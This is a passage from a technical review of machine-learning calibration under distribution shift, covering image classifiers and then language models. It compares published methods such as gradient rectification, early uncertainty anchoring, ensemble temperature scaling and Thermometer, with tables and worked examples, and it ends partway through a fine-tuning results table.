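4. If $g_m \cdot g_c$ is negative, the step would raise the calibration loss. The method then removes the conflicting part:

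$$g = g_m - \frac{g_m \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c$$

Suppose a network has only two weights, with $g_m = (1, -3)$ and $g_c = (1, 1)$. Then $g_m \cdot g_c = 1 - 3 = -2$, so the gradients conflict. Since $\|g_c\|^2 = 2$, the corrected gradient is $(1,-3) + (1,1) = (2,-2)$, and $(2,-2) \cdot (1,1) = 0$.

With a step size of 0.1, the original step would lower the main loss by about 1.0 and raise the calibration loss by about 0.2. The corrected step lowers the main loss by about 0.8 and leaves the calibration loss unchanged. Among all steps that don't raise the calibration loss, it is the closest to the original.

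#### A narrow guarantee

The calibration loss is "unchanged" only to first order, which assumes that its slope is constant over the step. Suppose the loss in the example is instead $\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two weights and both start at zero. Its gradient at the start is still $(1,1)$, but the corrected step leads to $(-0.2, 0.2)$, where the loss is 0.04 instead of 0. Small increases like this can add up over many steps.

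The guarantee also covers calibration only on the source training images. Networks often classify nearly all of these correctly, so a network that is nearly certain of its predictions can be well calibrated on them but overconfident on new images from the same domain. The proof doesn't cover unseen domains. Any benefit there depends on the filter and on whether fine detail is what changes between domains.

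### How much does the training itself add?

On Camelyon17, with a 121-layer network, the method reduced ECE from 12.2% with ordinary training to about 2.4%. Mixup and dual focal loss alone did nearly as well, at 2.6% and 2.7%. In a separate experiment on Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues report 1.1% for their method, so its two results differ by about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than its lead of about 0.2 points over mixup.

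The next table compares it with ordinary training on four other data sets, using 50-layer networks. All figures are percentages for shifted images.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary → rectified | ECE, ordinary → rectified | The same after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.6 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 7.1 | 15.2 → 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.0 → 51.3 | 38.3 → 9.9 | 14.1 → 10.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.3 → 23.6 | 35.5 → 16.5 | 14.3 → 13.0 |
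| Office-Home | 34.2 → 34.0 | 36.5 → 20.4 | 15.1 → 13.9 |

Without temperature scaling, rectified training lowers ECE by 16 to 28 points compared with ordinary training. When both networks use a temperature fitted on source data, the difference shrinks to 8 points on CIFAR-10-C, 4 on CIFAR-100-C, and just over 1 on Tiny-ImageNet-C and Office-Home. On the last two datasets, ordinary training with a temperature is better calibrated than rectified training without one.

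The clear gain on CIFAR-10-C is therefore the best evidence that the training does something temperature scaling can't. The gain probably depends on how well the filter matches the shift in the test data. One of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, JPEG compression, is almost the same operation as the filter, and several others add or remove fine detail. In Office-Home, art and clipart differ from photographs in shape and colour as well as fine detail, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains there are limited.

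The CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet figures in the table come from a version of the method that uses less compute. It freezes all but the final layer of an ordinarily trained network, then retrains that layer with filtering and projection. Training from scratch gave about the same ECE, 6.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 10.5% on CIFAR-100-C. Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's success to the network learning features that are stable across domains. This explanation is at best incomplete, because the frozen layers can't learn new features. Retraining the final layer only changes how existing features are weighted, and that seems to be enough for most of the improvement.

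#### Filtering without projection

Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. The table shows ECE in percent for 50-layer networks trained from scratch.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.2 | 22.6 |
| Dual focal loss only | 1.4 | 14.0 |
| Filtering without projection | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| Projection without filtering | 2.2 | 18.6 |
| Weighted sum of the two losses | 1.7 | 7.9 |
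| Full method | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Filtering alone improved calibration on corrupted images but made the network strongly underconfident on ordinary ones, much as a high temperature would. Adding projection corrected calibration on ordinary images while keeping the improvement on corrupted ones, which no single temperature could have done.

The parts don't always contribute this way. On iWildCam, filtering alone gave an ECE of 2.6% on new cameras, the same as the full method. PCGrad, an older way of resolving conflicts between gradients, treats both losses alike. It had an ECE of 2.7% and an accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 75.2% for the full method, so PCGrad is arguably the better choice for iWildCam.

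#### Settings that source data can't choose

Calibration under shift also depended on batch size, the number of images used for each training step. When Zhang and colleagues increased it from 32 to 512, ECE on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C rose steadily from 7.8% to 14.8%. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, ECE stayed between 0.8% and 2.3% and was lowest at a batch size of 64. Choosing the batch size by source ECE would therefore have selected 64, although 32 gave the lowest ECE on corrupted images.

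Zhang and colleagues chose the filter's strength and when to switch it on partly from results on corrupted test images, so their CIFAR-10-C figures are not strictly source-only. This is less of a concern for Camelyon17, where most of the settings were the same as on CIFAR.

### When accuracy changes

For the 50-layer networks, accuracy on shifted images changed by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to three transformer networks on Camelyon17, where accuracy changed much more. All figures are percentages.

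| Network | Accuracy, new hospital | ECE, new hospital | ECE, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 82.4 → 76.0 | 16.3 → 10.1 | 6.7 → 7.8 |
| Swin-Tiny | 82.7 → 91.5 | 16.0 → 8.2 | 4.7 → 6.2 |
| DeiT-Small | 80.5 → 82.3 | 18.3 → 9.0 | 10.7 → 5.1 |

ViT-Small became better calibrated but less accurate, misclassifying 240 out of a thousand tissue patches from the new hospital instead of 176. A hospital that sends doubtful cases to a doctor might accept the extra errors if the model's confidence now identifies mistakes better, but ECE doesn't measure that.

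The main loss, dual focal loss, is the most likely cause of the drop in accuracy. With this loss alone, accuracy at the new hospital fell to 72.9% for ViT-Small and 73.9% for DeiT-Small, but rose to 87.2% for Swin-Tiny. Adding filtering and projection recovered about 3 points for ViT-Small.

Accuracy on the validation images did not predict these differences. It fell for all three networks with the full method, including by 3.5 points for Swin-Tiny, which gained almost 9 points at the new hospital. Both the loss and the gain are uncertain because they are averages over three runs, and accuracy on Camelyon17 varies a lot between runs, as it did for Wald and colleagues.

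The first-order guarantee is weak in practice. The projection was supposed to protect source calibration, but ECE on the validation images rose for two of the three networks.

### Using an early version of the network

Filtering and label smoothing require someone to decide in advance how much to limit the network's confidence. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) get this information from the network itself. They found that calibration on validation images is often best early in training. After that, accuracy rises slightly, but the network's confidence gets close to 100% even on images where it used to be low.

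Their method, early uncertainty anchoring, saves a copy of the network at that early stage and starts the main training with two extra terms in the loss:

$$L = \text{NLL} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $p$ is the network's current prediction and $p^{\text{early}}$ is the saved copy's prediction for the same image. The third set of probabilities, $q$, comes from the saved copy's features. For each class, the method averages the features of that class's training images, giving more weight to images that the copy classified confidently. The closer an image's features are to a class average, the higher that class's probability in $q$.

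As with CaliGen, the loss amounts to training on softened labels. The target is the average of the true label, $p^{\text{early}}$ and $q$, with weights in the ratio $1 : \alpha : \beta$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, if the copy gives a difficult dog picture a 60% probability of "dog" and $q$ gives it 70%, the target is (1 + 0.12 + 0.14)/1.4 = 90% dog. For an easy picture with probabilities of 99% and 95%, the target is 99%, whereas label smoothing would soften both pictures' labels equally.

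The method uses no target data. Xie and colleagues choose the early stage using images held out from the training set. They use pass 60 of 200 for most networks on CIFAR and pass 40 of 100 on Tiny-ImageNet. Their schedule first reduces the size of the training steps at these same points, which may be why calibration is best there, since smaller steps let a network fit its training images more closely.

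For 50-layer networks, the in-distribution results, in percent, were:

| Data | Accuracy: ordinary, focal, early anchor | ECE: ordinary, focal, early anchor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6, 94.4, 94.6 | 3.4, 1.8, 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.8, 75.9, 77.7 | 9.2, 1.8, 1.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.5, 62.9, 65.3 | 5.5, 1.6, 1.4 |

Focal loss lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points, while anchoring to an early copy kept accuracy the same or raised it slightly. Anchoring to a late copy gave slightly higher accuracy, but ECE was 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 6.2% on CIFAR-100.

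On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, Xie and colleagues report a lower ECE than most rival training methods at every strength of corruption. Their image comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, so it doesn't show whether early anchoring beats the alternative that needs the least compute. The early copy was also trained only on source images. It has lower confidence on images that are difficult within the source, and a network that preserves this pattern may not have lower confidence on images from a new scanner.

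### Slowing down the final layer

A still simpler proposal saves the data that post-hoc calibration usually sets aside. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, treat the final layer as the calibrator and train it together with the rest of the network, on the same images and with the same loss. The only difference from ordinary training is that the final layer learns more slowly:

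$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \lambda_c \nabla_{\theta_c} L, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \lambda_f \nabla_{\theta_f} L, \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f$$

where $\theta_c$ are the weights of the final layer, $\theta_f$ are all the others, and $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_f$ are their step sizes. The method needs no target data, no separate calibration set and no extra weights, but someone still has to choose $\lambda_c$.

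The reasoning comes from game theory. Ordinary post-hoc calibration starts from a finished network, although many different networks may fit the training data equally well. Training the network and the calibrator together lets the calibrator influence which of these networks results. Their different step sizes let the network adapt to the calibrator faster than the calibrator changes.

Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained a temperature and a matrix-scaling layer in this way, on photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On in-distribution images, the jointly trained calibrators mostly matched or beat the same calibrators fitted afterwards on a validation set. The main exception was matrix scaling on CIFAR-10, where separate calibration data seemed to help. The slow final layer did about as well as the versions with extra weights.

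This fits the result that retraining only the final layer gave most of the benefit of gradient rectification. But Zhang and colleagues retrained that layer on filtered images, which add information about how other domains might differ, and a smaller step size does not.

### A training loss that uses target images

The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues is also a training method, but it needs unlabelled target images, so it isn't source-only. Their condition for calibration to carry over from source to target is that predictions made with the same confidence are equally likely to be correct in both domains. The method makes this condition a term in the training loss.

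Since the target images have no labels, the network gets a second output layer that estimates these chances. In a simplified form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ECL}} = \sum_{j} w_j\,\bigl|\bar{q}_{s,j} - \bar{q}_{t,j}\bigr|$$

where $w_j$ is the share of target images in confidence bin $j$, and $\bar{q}_{s,j}$ and $\bar{q}_{t,j}$ are the second layer's average estimates for the source and target images in that bin. Suppose 40% of the target images have a confidence near 90%, and the second layer estimates an 88% chance for source images in that bin but 70% for target images. The bin then adds 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 points to the loss. Training reduces the loss by moving doubtful target images to lower confidence levels.

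Chance differences between the two averages would inflate the loss in small batches, so the method keeps running averages across batches. A more basic weakness is that the second layer learns only from source labels. If it is as overconfident about the target as the classifier is, the two averages match and the loss stays close to zero.

With photographed house numbers as the target, the loss reduced a small network's ECE from 61.9% to 21.5% and raised its accuracy by 1.7 points. A 40-layer network's ECE fell from 80.8% to 38.4%, but its accuracy also fell by 1.2 points. Both networks were still poorly calibrated, though much less so than networks trained with losses that used only the source. Soft-ECE and two similar losses never changed ECE on the target by more than 1.3 points, probably because there was little miscalibration on the source to correct, which is also why temperature scaling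 hardly helped on the house numbers.

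## Which methods hold up in independent tests on real shifts?

In a test of 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, adding some unrelated images to the validation set before fitting the calibrator worked best for calibrating a single network for a new domain. For an ensemble, which averages several networks' predictions, fitting an ordinary temperature for each network before averaging worked better. Both choices often made calibration worse on in-distribution data. In newer benchmarks, in-distribution results were also a poor guide to which method or model would be best calibrated in other domains.

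### Eight natural shifts

Many of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often on artificially corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues proposed no new method and compared existing ones on these tasks:

| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | Some kinds of each animal | Other kinds of the same animals |
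| Objects and living things (Entity30) | 30 | Some kinds from each class | Other kinds from the same classes |
| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 182 | One set of cameras | Cameras in other places |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | One collection | Another collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | One collection | Two other collections |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | One scanner model | Five other models and another type of image |
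| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs | Clipart, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches |

In four of these tasks (wild animals, X-rays, eye disease and everyday objects), the shift also changes how common each class is, so it isn't purely a covariate shift.

For each task, the researchers trained six kinds of network from scratch and fine-tuned four pre-trained models, or five for the medical tasks. They trained each of the resulting 84 combinations of task and network separately with five losses: ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing with entropy regularisation, and focal loss. They then compared ten post-hoc calibrators by ECE and Brier score, on both in-distribution and shifted images.

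### What worked for single networks

On every task, the networks trained from scratch were best calibrated under shift when the calibrator's validation set included photographs of textures. This held for both scores and all five losses. The textures helped even on medical tasks, where the networks' features for textures often differed greatly from those for the task's own images. The unrelated images therefore don't need to resemble the target.

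Plain temperature scaling with textures gave the most consistent results across the eight tasks and did at least as well as energy-based scaling. To check this, Roschewitz and colleagues ranked all combinations of loss and calibrator for each network and task. Calibrators with textures differed significantly from those without, but not from one another. The test compares dozens of combinations at once, so it could miss modest differences. Still, there is little reason to choose energy-based scaling, which is more complicated.

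Density-aware calibration, which raises the temperature for images far from the training data, helped substantially on mammograms but made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. On tumour tissue, it worsened calibration under shift when combined with energy-based scaling. In its inventors' tests on corrupted images, it had almost always lowered ECE, so success on artificial corruptions is weak evidence that a method will work at a new hospital.

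The one tested calibrator that can change predictions tended to lower balanced accuracy (the average of each class's accuracy) on in-distribution data and under shift.

#### Does the training loss still matter?

Without post-hoc calibration, networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was about half that of ordinarily trained networks. Neither technique alone was as consistent. The uncorrected outputs of networks trained with both techniques did not differ significantly from those of calibrators fitted with textures.

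After post-hoc calibration, however, no loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. Changing the loss also had no consistent effect on balanced accuracy. It therefore makes most sense for someone who can't calibrate the network afterwards, for example because they have no labelled data to spare.

### The cost on familiar images

Better calibration under shift came with worse in-distribution calibration on five of the eight tasks: Living17, Entity30, eye disease, tumour tissue and chest X-rays. This trade-off was clearest in ECE and for calibrators fitted with textures. Temperature scaling has this trade-off because, again, a single temperature can't suit both easy and hard images.

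The trade-off also appears with a very different method. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) replaced a network's final layer with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that expresses uncertainty about the function it has learned. On satellite images, this roughly halved ECE under heavy simulated cloud but tripled it when the images were clear, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

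This doesn't always hold. Zhang and colleagues used gradient rectification to improve calibration on both kinds of data for some networks, but the evidence comes only from their own tests.

#### Who should accept it?

Suppose a method raises calibration error by $a$ points on familiar images and lowers it by $b$ points on shifted ones. If a share $q$ of future images is shifted, the average error falls when $qb > (1-q)a$, which means

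$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

For the Gaussian process, $a$ is 7.2 points. If the method removed 20 points of error on cloudy images, it would be worth using when more than 26% of the images were cloudy.

Overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence, because an overconfident mistake may escape review, while an underconfident correct answer only takes up a doctor's time. If the error is overconfidence on cloudy images and underconfidence on clear ones, and overconfidence is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 7.2/(7.2 + 60), or 11%.

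The trade-off is probably worthwhile for a company that sells a classifier to many hospitals with different scanners, but probably not for a hospital that uses the classifier only on the scanner it was trained for and rarely sees anything unusual. Without target data, one can measure $a$ but has to guess $b$, so the formula is only a rough guide.

The compromise is sometimes avoidable. For example, a hospital that knows which images come from its new scanner can use the source-fitted temperature for images from the old scanner and a higher temperature for images from the new one.

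### Should ensembles be calibrated before or after averaging?

Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that averaging calibrated predictions usually gives an underconfident ensemble, so they recommend calibrating the ensemble's own prediction. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) also argue for averaging before calibrating. On a new domain, however, this underconfidence can be useful.

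Averaging the confidence of several networks can make an ensemble underconfident. In an invented example, three networks each have 80% confidence in one of two equally common classes and are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three agree on 52% of the images, where their average confidence is 80% but they are right 98% of the time. On the rest, one network disagrees and gives the majority's class only 20%, so the average confidence in that class is (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60%, but the majority is right 80% of the time.

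Now suppose each network's accuracy falls to 60% on a new domain while its confidence stays at 80%.

| | Source accuracy | Source confidence | Target accuracy | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibrated network | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Average of the three | 90% | 70% | 65% | 66% |
| Average, then temperature scaling on source data | 90% | 89% | 65% | 84% |

Calibrating only the separate networks leaves the ensemble 19 points underconfident on the source but almost perfectly calibrated on the target. Calibrating their average instead corrects the ensemble's confidence on the source but makes it 19 points overconfident on the target, because the best temperature, about 0.31, raises confidence everywhere. The effect is weaker with real networks because they share many of their mistakes.

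Roschewitz and colleagues found the same pattern in ensembles of three randomly chosen models. Temperature scaling before averaging always gave a lower ECE on the shifted images than scaling afterwards, but scaling afterwards was better for in-distribution images on five of the eight tasks. Whatever the calibration method, ensembles had lower ECE under shift than their members did on average.

Unrelated images were the best remedy for single networks, but they often worsened the calibration of ensembles. They did so under shift on mammograms, eye disease and tumour tissue, and did even more damage on in-distribution data. In the example, if textures had lowered each network's confidence from 80% to 70%, the averaged confidence would be 64% on the source and 60% on the target, which is too low on both. This can't be the whole explanation, because textures also did harm when the researchers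 calibrated after averaging.

Ensembles also help less when their members are very similar. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five final layers trained on the same frozen network, which only partly reduced ECE under moderate cloud. For one network, it lowered ECE by 2.6 points under moderate cloud but raised it by 2.7 under the heaviest cloud. The members shared the same features, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

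### Calibration that also raises accuracy

Temperature scaling before averaging can change an ensemble's predicted class, even though it never changes a single network's. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that this can happen even when all members share one temperature. Scaling after averaging does not change the ensemble's predicted class.

For example, one network might give a picture 99% for dog, while another gives it 80% for horse and 20% for dog. The average for dog is 59.5%, so the ensemble predicts dog. If calibration lowers the first network's confidence to 70% and leaves the second's unchanged, the average for dog falls to 45% and the prediction becomes horse, because the more overconfident network had too much influence on the average before calibration.

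Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, used this effect to improve accuracy. They combined a standard network with a robust one, which was more accurate on the new domain but usually less accurate on the source. One way they got a robust network was to retrain only the final layer of a pre-trained model instead of all its layers. The method has two steps:

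1. For each network, find the temperature at which its average confidence on held-out source data equals its accuracy there.
2. Average the two networks' probabilities.

It uses no target data. Averaged over eleven natural shifts, including new animal types, camera locations and visual styles, the accuracies were:

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
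| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Calibration contributed only part of this gain. Over the eleven natural shifts and three artificial ones, averaging the networks without calibrating them gave 73.1% accuracy under shift, and calibrating them first raised it to 74.7%.

The networks' calibration did not carry over well to shifted data. The standard network's ECE rose from 1.6% on in-distribution data to 11.3% under shift, and the robust network's rose from 2.3% to 6.8%. These figures are for the separate networks, so they don't measure how well calibrated the ensembles were. Averaging the two networks can still improve accuracy if their confidence levels are comparable, even when both are too high. Sometimes the levels weren't comparable, and the standard network was more confident than the robust one but less accurate.

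The ensemble did not beat the robust network on the three artificial shifts, which reverse a misleading clue. In one of them, waterbirds mostly appear against water in training, and the test includes waterbirds on land. On each model's worst group, the standard networks averaged 61% accuracy, the robust ones 83%, and the ensembles about 75%, judging from the overall averages. When a clue is missing from the new domain, the standard network tends to become unsure, so the robust network determines the ensemble's prediction, but a reversed clue makes the standard network confidently wrong, which moves the ensemble's average toward the wrong answer.

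### Are pre-trained models better calibrated?

In Roschewitz and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than the networks trained from scratch, whichever calibrator the researchers used. The improvement came from pre-training rather than model size, because calibration tended to get worse with size among the networks trained from scratch, and a pre-trained transformer was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch.

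Post-hoc calibration still helped. Temperature scaling with textures gave the fine-tuned models the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. The best results of all came from ensembles of fine-tuned models in which each member had its own temperature fitted before averaging.

Some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the target domain. Models such as CLIP learned from huge collections of web images, which presumably include clipart and sketches, so DomainNet's styles may not be unseen for them. Familiarity would be less likely to explain an advantage on images from a new mammography scanner.

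#### When the model is underconfident at first

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found an exception to the usual pattern when it compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were underconfident on in-distribution images. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so it brought these models' confidence closer to their accuracy. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, the newer models' uncorrected ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

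Source-fitted temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence and removes this safety margin. It lowered ConvNeXt's in-distribution ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, but worsened the model's calibration on photographs selected because an older network had misclassified them. For EVA, it raised ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest strength of artificial corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. As on DomainNet, a fitted temperature below 1 is a sign that scaling may worsen calibration under shift.

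The pattern did not hold after fine-tuning on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models on photographs of skin conditions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose as accuracy fell, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. The direction of the calibration error therefore needs checking on source data after fine-tuning, not just for the original model.

#### Pre-training on similar images

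Lehmann and colleagues found that models pre-trained on satellite images were, on average, worse calibrated on corrupted satellite images than models pre-trained on ordinary photographs. They froze eight satellite models and seven photograph models and trained only a final layer on each. On clean images the two groups were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five strengths each, the satellite models had the higher average ECE in all fifteen conditions.

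Ordinary temperature scaling did not help. Under moderate cloud, it raised ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% for the satellite models and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the others. Both groups had an ECE below 4% on clean images, so the temperature had little error to correct.

When the images deteriorated, the satellite models' features changed less than the other models' did, even though accuracy fell just as much. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the final layer therefore received little information about the deterioration. They treat this as a hypothesis, because the two groups also differ in architecture and training. The study uses artificial shifts, so it is weaker evidence about natural shifts than it is against the assumption that any relevant pre-training is sufficient.

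Results for medical models that link images with text are mixed. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) found that models pre-trained on medical data generally had a lower ECE than general-purpose ones. But MedCLIP, which was pre-trained on medical data, was particularly badly calibrated on chest X-rays.

### What ECE and the Brier score miss

A much less accurate model can have an ECE about as good as that of more accurate ones. The simplest model in Lehmann and colleagues' study computed its features with untrained filters. Its accuracy on clean images was 74%, about ten points below the pre-trained models' average, but its ECE was 3.9%, compared with averages of 3.4% and 3.8% for the two pre-trained groups.

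The Brier score would show that difference because it also reflects accuracy. For the same reason, fine-tuned models and ensembles in Roschewitz and colleagues' study had a more striking advantage in the Brier score than in ECE.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, recommend comparing a model's score before and after post-hoc calibration. Temperature scaling leaves the refinement loss unchanged, so any fall in the Brier score comes entirely from better calibration. Other calibrators can lose information by giving different predictions the same probability or changing the predicted class. The Brier score reflects that loss, but ECE can miss it. In nearly 2,000 experiments using this approach, smooth calibrators did better than those that sort predictions into bins. Those experiments did not focus on shifted data, so the ranking may not hold on a new domain.

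Hospitals care whether the least confident predictions contain most of the mistakes, but neither score measures this directly. Lehmann and colleagues tested it by setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions and measuring how much accuracy improved on the rest. The improvement shrank to almost nothing as the corruption became severe.

### Choosing a method without target data

The obvious way to choose a calibration method is by lowest ECE on held-out source data. To test how well this works for medical images, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven methods on in-distribution data and again on shifted data, using retinal images, chest X-rays and tissue images. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is essentially the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

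Across the 30 comparisons, the average $\tau$ was −0.06. This means that for any two methods, the one that was better on familiar images was also better on shifted ones only about 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. No comparison showed a significant positive correlation. With only seven methods, a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance in a single comparison, but if such correlations were common, the average should still have been clearly above zero.

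Choosing between models is just as hard. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 models by ECE on clean images and again under moderate cloud, and the two rankings barely agreed ($\tau$ = 0.07). The rankings under moderate and heavy cloud agreed much better ($\tau$ = 0.72), so some models were better calibrated under cloud, but ECE on clean images didn't predict which.

The same problem affects the settings within a method. When Kumar and colleagues chose how much weight to give each of their two networks by maximising accuracy on source data, accuracy under shift averaged 72.1% across fourteen data sets. Calibrating the networks and then weighting them equally gave 74.7%, with similar in-distribution accuracy. Tuning on source data can give too much weight to the standard network because it is usually more accurate there.

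Roschewitz and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.05$ for label smoothing and $\alpha = 0.1$ for entropy regularisation on all eight tasks. They chose these values for their average in-distribution calibration across tasks, reasoning that nobody can tune for a shift they haven't seen. They also used the same 10% share of textures throughout, but chose it after looking at results under shift. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, set the weights of their style and content losses separately for each benchmark.

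Tuning a method's settings to each data set may improve its published results, but a new user still has to choose new settings. Fixed settings are probably not the best for any particular task, so results with them are a fairer indication of what someone with a new task can expect. A user with several labelled source domains can also leave out each one in turn, fit the method on the others, and compare ECE on the domain left out. This takes more computing than using a single validation set, but it tests the method on a change of domain.

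## Does calibration learned on some tasks carry over in language models?

Calibration learned on some tasks usually carries over partly to others. It carries over best when the new task is similar in kind and difficulty to the old ones, as when a model trained on mathematics problems in one language is tested on them in another. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so these findings are less certain for the largest models.

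For a language model, a change of domain means a new task, subject or language. Confidence can also mean several things.

### Three kinds of confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a language model works much like an image classifier. It computes a logit for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer letter it picks, and temperature scaling works as before.

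A free-form answer has many tokens, so there is no single probability to read off. Researchers use three substitutes:

- **Token probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 100%, its confidence is about 90%.
- **A stated number** is a percentage that the model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right.
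- **Agreement** is the share of other sampled answers to the same question that match the model's answer.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared all three confidence measures on mathematics and factual questions, using nine models that write out their reasoning before answering. Without calibration, average ECE was 9.0% for agreement among 100 samples, 19.7% for token probabilities and 26.8% for stated confidence, even though the researchers used the best of ten prompts for the last. The ECE for token probabilities rose to 29.6% when they covered only the final answer. The model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the final answer's tokens get high probabilities whether or not it is right.

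### A temperature from other subjects

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, tested how well a temperature carries over between subjects. They used LLaMA-2-Chat, with seven billion weights, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they fitted one temperature on the other 56. They also tested free-form answers on MRQA, fitting on six data sets and testing on six others. For these, they reduced the problem to a choice between "yes" and "no" by asking the model whether its own answer was correct. The table gives the average ECE in percent.

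| Method | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 26.0 | 12.7 |
| Temperature from other tasks | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| Thermometer | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Oracle temperature | 6.2 | 2.9 |

The temperature from other tasks closed 71% of the gap between no calibration and the oracle on MMLU, and 57% on MRQA. The closest counterpart for image classifiers gave broadly similar results. Gong and colleagues fitted a shared temperature on separate calibration domains, and it closed 61% of the gap on DomainNet and 40% on Office-Home.

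Thermometer tries to close the rest of the gap by predicting a temperature for each new task:

1. A small network $\psi$ takes the language model's internal features $\phi(x)$ for a prompt $x$ and outputs a positive number.
2. The average of these numbers over $N$ prompts from a task is the task's temperature:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n))$$

3. Training adjusts $\psi$ to minimise the NLL on many labelled tasks at their predicted temperatures, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1.
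4. For a new task, the user collects unlabelled prompts and computes the average.

The last step uses data from the target, so Thermometer is not source-only. Shen and colleagues also tried predicting a separate temperature for each question. That version needs no batch of prompts in advance, so it is source-only, much like Yu and colleagues' multi-domain temperature scaling for images. Predicting a temperature for each question gave consistently slightly worse calibration than using the averaged temperature.

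The unlabelled prompts don't always help much. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, Thermometer's ECE for LLaMA-2-Chat was within noise of the ECE from an ordinary temperature fitted on other tasks. On a new MMLU subject, fitting an ordinary temperature to about thirty labelled questions could work as well as Thermometer.

The number of training tasks also matters. Thermometer's ECE on MMLU fell sharply between five and ten training subjects, then more slowly up to 56. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* maps tasks by the model's average confidence and accuracy on each, so checking whether the training tasks cover a new task requires labelled answers for the new task.

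### Fine-tuning on easy questions

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it badly overconfident. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other multiple-choice sets. SciQ and ARC-Challenge also cover science, and ARC-Challenge contains questions that simple retrieval and word matching fail to answer. CommonsenseQA asks about everyday situations.

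Their method, early uncertainty anchoring, keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy, as it does for image classifiers. For language models, the copy is either the original pre-trained model or a version saved after 5 to 15 fine-tuning steps, chosen using validation data. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, in percent.

| Fine-tuning | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
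|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 / 6.5 | 79.8 / 18.3 | 92.4 / 6.7 | 72.1 / 25.4 |
| Label smoothing | 91.9 / 3.8 | 76.2 / 18.7 | 90.9 / 5.0 | 72.2 / 21.8 |
| Focal loss | 91.9 / 4.3 | 77.0 / 16.3 | 91.0 / 5.5 | 72.9 / 19.5 |
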